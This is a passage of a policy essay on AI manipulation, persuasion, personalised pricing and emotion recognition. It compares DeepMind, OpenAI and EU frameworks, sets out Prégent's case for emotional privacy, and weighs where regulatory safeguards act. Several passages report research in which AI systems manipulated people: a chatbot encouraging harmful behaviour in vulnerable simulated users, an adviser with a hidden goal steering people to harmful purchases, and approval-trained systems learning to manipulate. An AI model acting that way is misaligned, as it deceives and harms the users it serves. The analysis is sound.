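Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in its models. King describes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company bases its tests for this ability, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on its nine experiments on manipulation.

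OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, limits on their use in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. One argument for the change is that persuasion has no obvious point at which it becomes catastrophic, since its effects fade and people have to open the chat to be exposed to it. But a threshold requires a company to test a model before people use it, while investigations usually begin afterward.

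The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Its description of the risk includes personalised targeting. OpenAI and Google have signed the code, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks.

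These policies cover severe or widespread harm. A sales system that costs each customer €60 would probably fall far below DeepMind's threshold.

### If emotion recognition worked

Much of the criticism of emotion recognition is that it doesn't work. The AI Act's recitals mention serious concerns about its scientific basis. According to Biometric Update, EPIC, an American privacy group, based its recommendation to EU regulators on the "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work". The Genetic Literacy Project opinion piece *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) argues that critics contradict themselves, because software that can't detect emotions can't invade privacy by detecting them.

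The accusation is only partly fair. A job applicant can still lose the job because software wrongly labels them as nervous, and they may have to reveal private matters to prove it wrong. But an argument based on errors gets weaker as the software improves.

Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, asks what would be wrong with emotion-recognition software that worked. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) argues for asking this early because the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, but by the time they are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it.

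Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, argues that accurate software would shift attention from what people do to whether their feelings match it. A teacher hides frustration so as not to discourage a struggling student, and a nurse sounds calm to reassure a patient. This works partly because other people can't see everything the teacher or nurse feels. If software revealed those feelings, a school might judge the teacher for being irritated, when it should value how well the teacher contained the irritation. Someone who apologises while still a little angry, and means to get over it, might look like a liar.

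On this view, better accuracy can make the harm worse. Prégent therefore argues that people have a moral right to emotional privacy, meaning they should be able to manage how much of their emotional life others can read. Consent wouldn't protect this right at work, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Human review of each decision would come too late if the institution already treated the software's reading as proof of sincerity. Prégent would keep emotion data out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of trustworthiness.

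One objection is that people would adapt: most already know that nurses get anxious, and they might learn to treat a reading of anxiety as unimportant. Prégent replies that some practices can't survive complete transparency because they depend on people being able to commit to an attitude before their feelings catch up. This seems right if people treat the software's reading as final, but less so if they treat it as one more piece of information. Nobody can test which they would do until such software exists.

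The strongest counterargument concerns uses in medicine and safety. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) reports Prégent's view that the technology could help doctors detect neurological disorders earlier and help some people recognise others' emotions. Prégent also accepts closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings with their own standards of evidence and accountability.

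Prégent gives the hardest example. A hospital's software flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable, and her employer stops her from operating. She is going through a divorce and worried about a child, but says she can do the job. Patients have an interest in knowing if she is likely to make a mistake. But even if the software has correctly identified her distress, the hospital would still need evidence that surgeons in her state make more errors. SPOT, an American airport programme that cost about $900 million, had the same problem. Signs of stress in travellers may have been real, but they did not reliably indicate a threat.

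Exceptions made for safety can also spread to other uses. In *Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind*, Rinaldi (2027) argues that exemptions for the police and the military let surveillance technology move into routine government, and proposes an absolute ban based on freedom of thought. A narrower rule would let a hospital use the software for safety if it could show that the readings predict errors, but forbid using the readings for anything else, such as deciding promotions.

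### Where each safeguard acts

The safeguards interrupt the chain from signal to estimate, action and effect at different points.

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | A rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | Signal | China's limits on sharing companion-app conversations |
| A ban on inferring emotions | Estimate | The EU ban at work and in education |
| Limits on what a system is optimised for | Action | China's ban on designing companion apps to cause addiction |
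| Disclosure | Effect | New York's notice about personal prices |
| An agent on the user's side | Signal and effect | None of the laws described here |

Limits on data protect people better against personalized prices than against persuasion. A political campaign's chatbot would be almost as persuasive without personal information, but a phone company could take the whole gain from a sale only if it knew exactly how much each customer was willing to pay.

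Data limits could also stop a system from singling out vulnerable people. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of simulated users needed some clue to identify them. But the limits would have to be strict, because the digital twins built from interviews stayed almost as accurate when researchers deleted most of each transcript. Strict limits would also make it harder for a system to help people, for example by reminding a forgetful customer.

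A ban on estimates is easy to get around when a system acts directly on signals without first making an estimate, as Manzoor and colleagues' sales system does.

The best evidence supports limiting what a system is optimised for. Changing only the score that Dezfouli and colleagues' artificial trustee was trained to maximise made it share fairly with investors instead of exploiting them. Sabour and colleagues' adviser led far more people to make harmful purchases when it had a hidden goal.

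Enforcing such limits is harder. A company can declare a harmless goal but reward something else in training. Williams and colleagues found that even training on users' approval can teach a system to manipulate, and that filtering the training data can leave subtler manipulation behind. Regulators would therefore need to see what a company rewards in training or measure how the system affects people. A cap on an AI's speed and message length is easier to check. Such a cap removed an AI's lead over expert debaters, but it would also make an honest assistant less useful.

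Disclosure has had mixed results. Participants in election experiments changed their views even though they knew an AI was trying to persuade them, and people who recognised a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn in. But ChatGPT became less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, and the "one more thing" tactic worked less well when people thought it was meant to manipulate them. A notice that explains what the company wants may therefore work better than one that only identifies the chatbot as an AI.

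An AI agent could deal with a company on a user's behalf. The company then couldn't observe the user's voice or hesitations, and the agent could compare prices or filter out appeals to guilt. The evidence so far comes from bargaining and suggests that a poor agent can leave its user worse off. In Anthropic's office marketplace, people with the weaker model got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. People may also offer less to an opponent they believe is an AI.

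A capable agent would also need information about its owner's weaknesses, which the company running it could exploit unless the company had a duty to serve her interests. Simpler protection needs much less information. For example, a program needs only the date when a television package's free months end to ask the customer, the day before, whether she wants to keep it.
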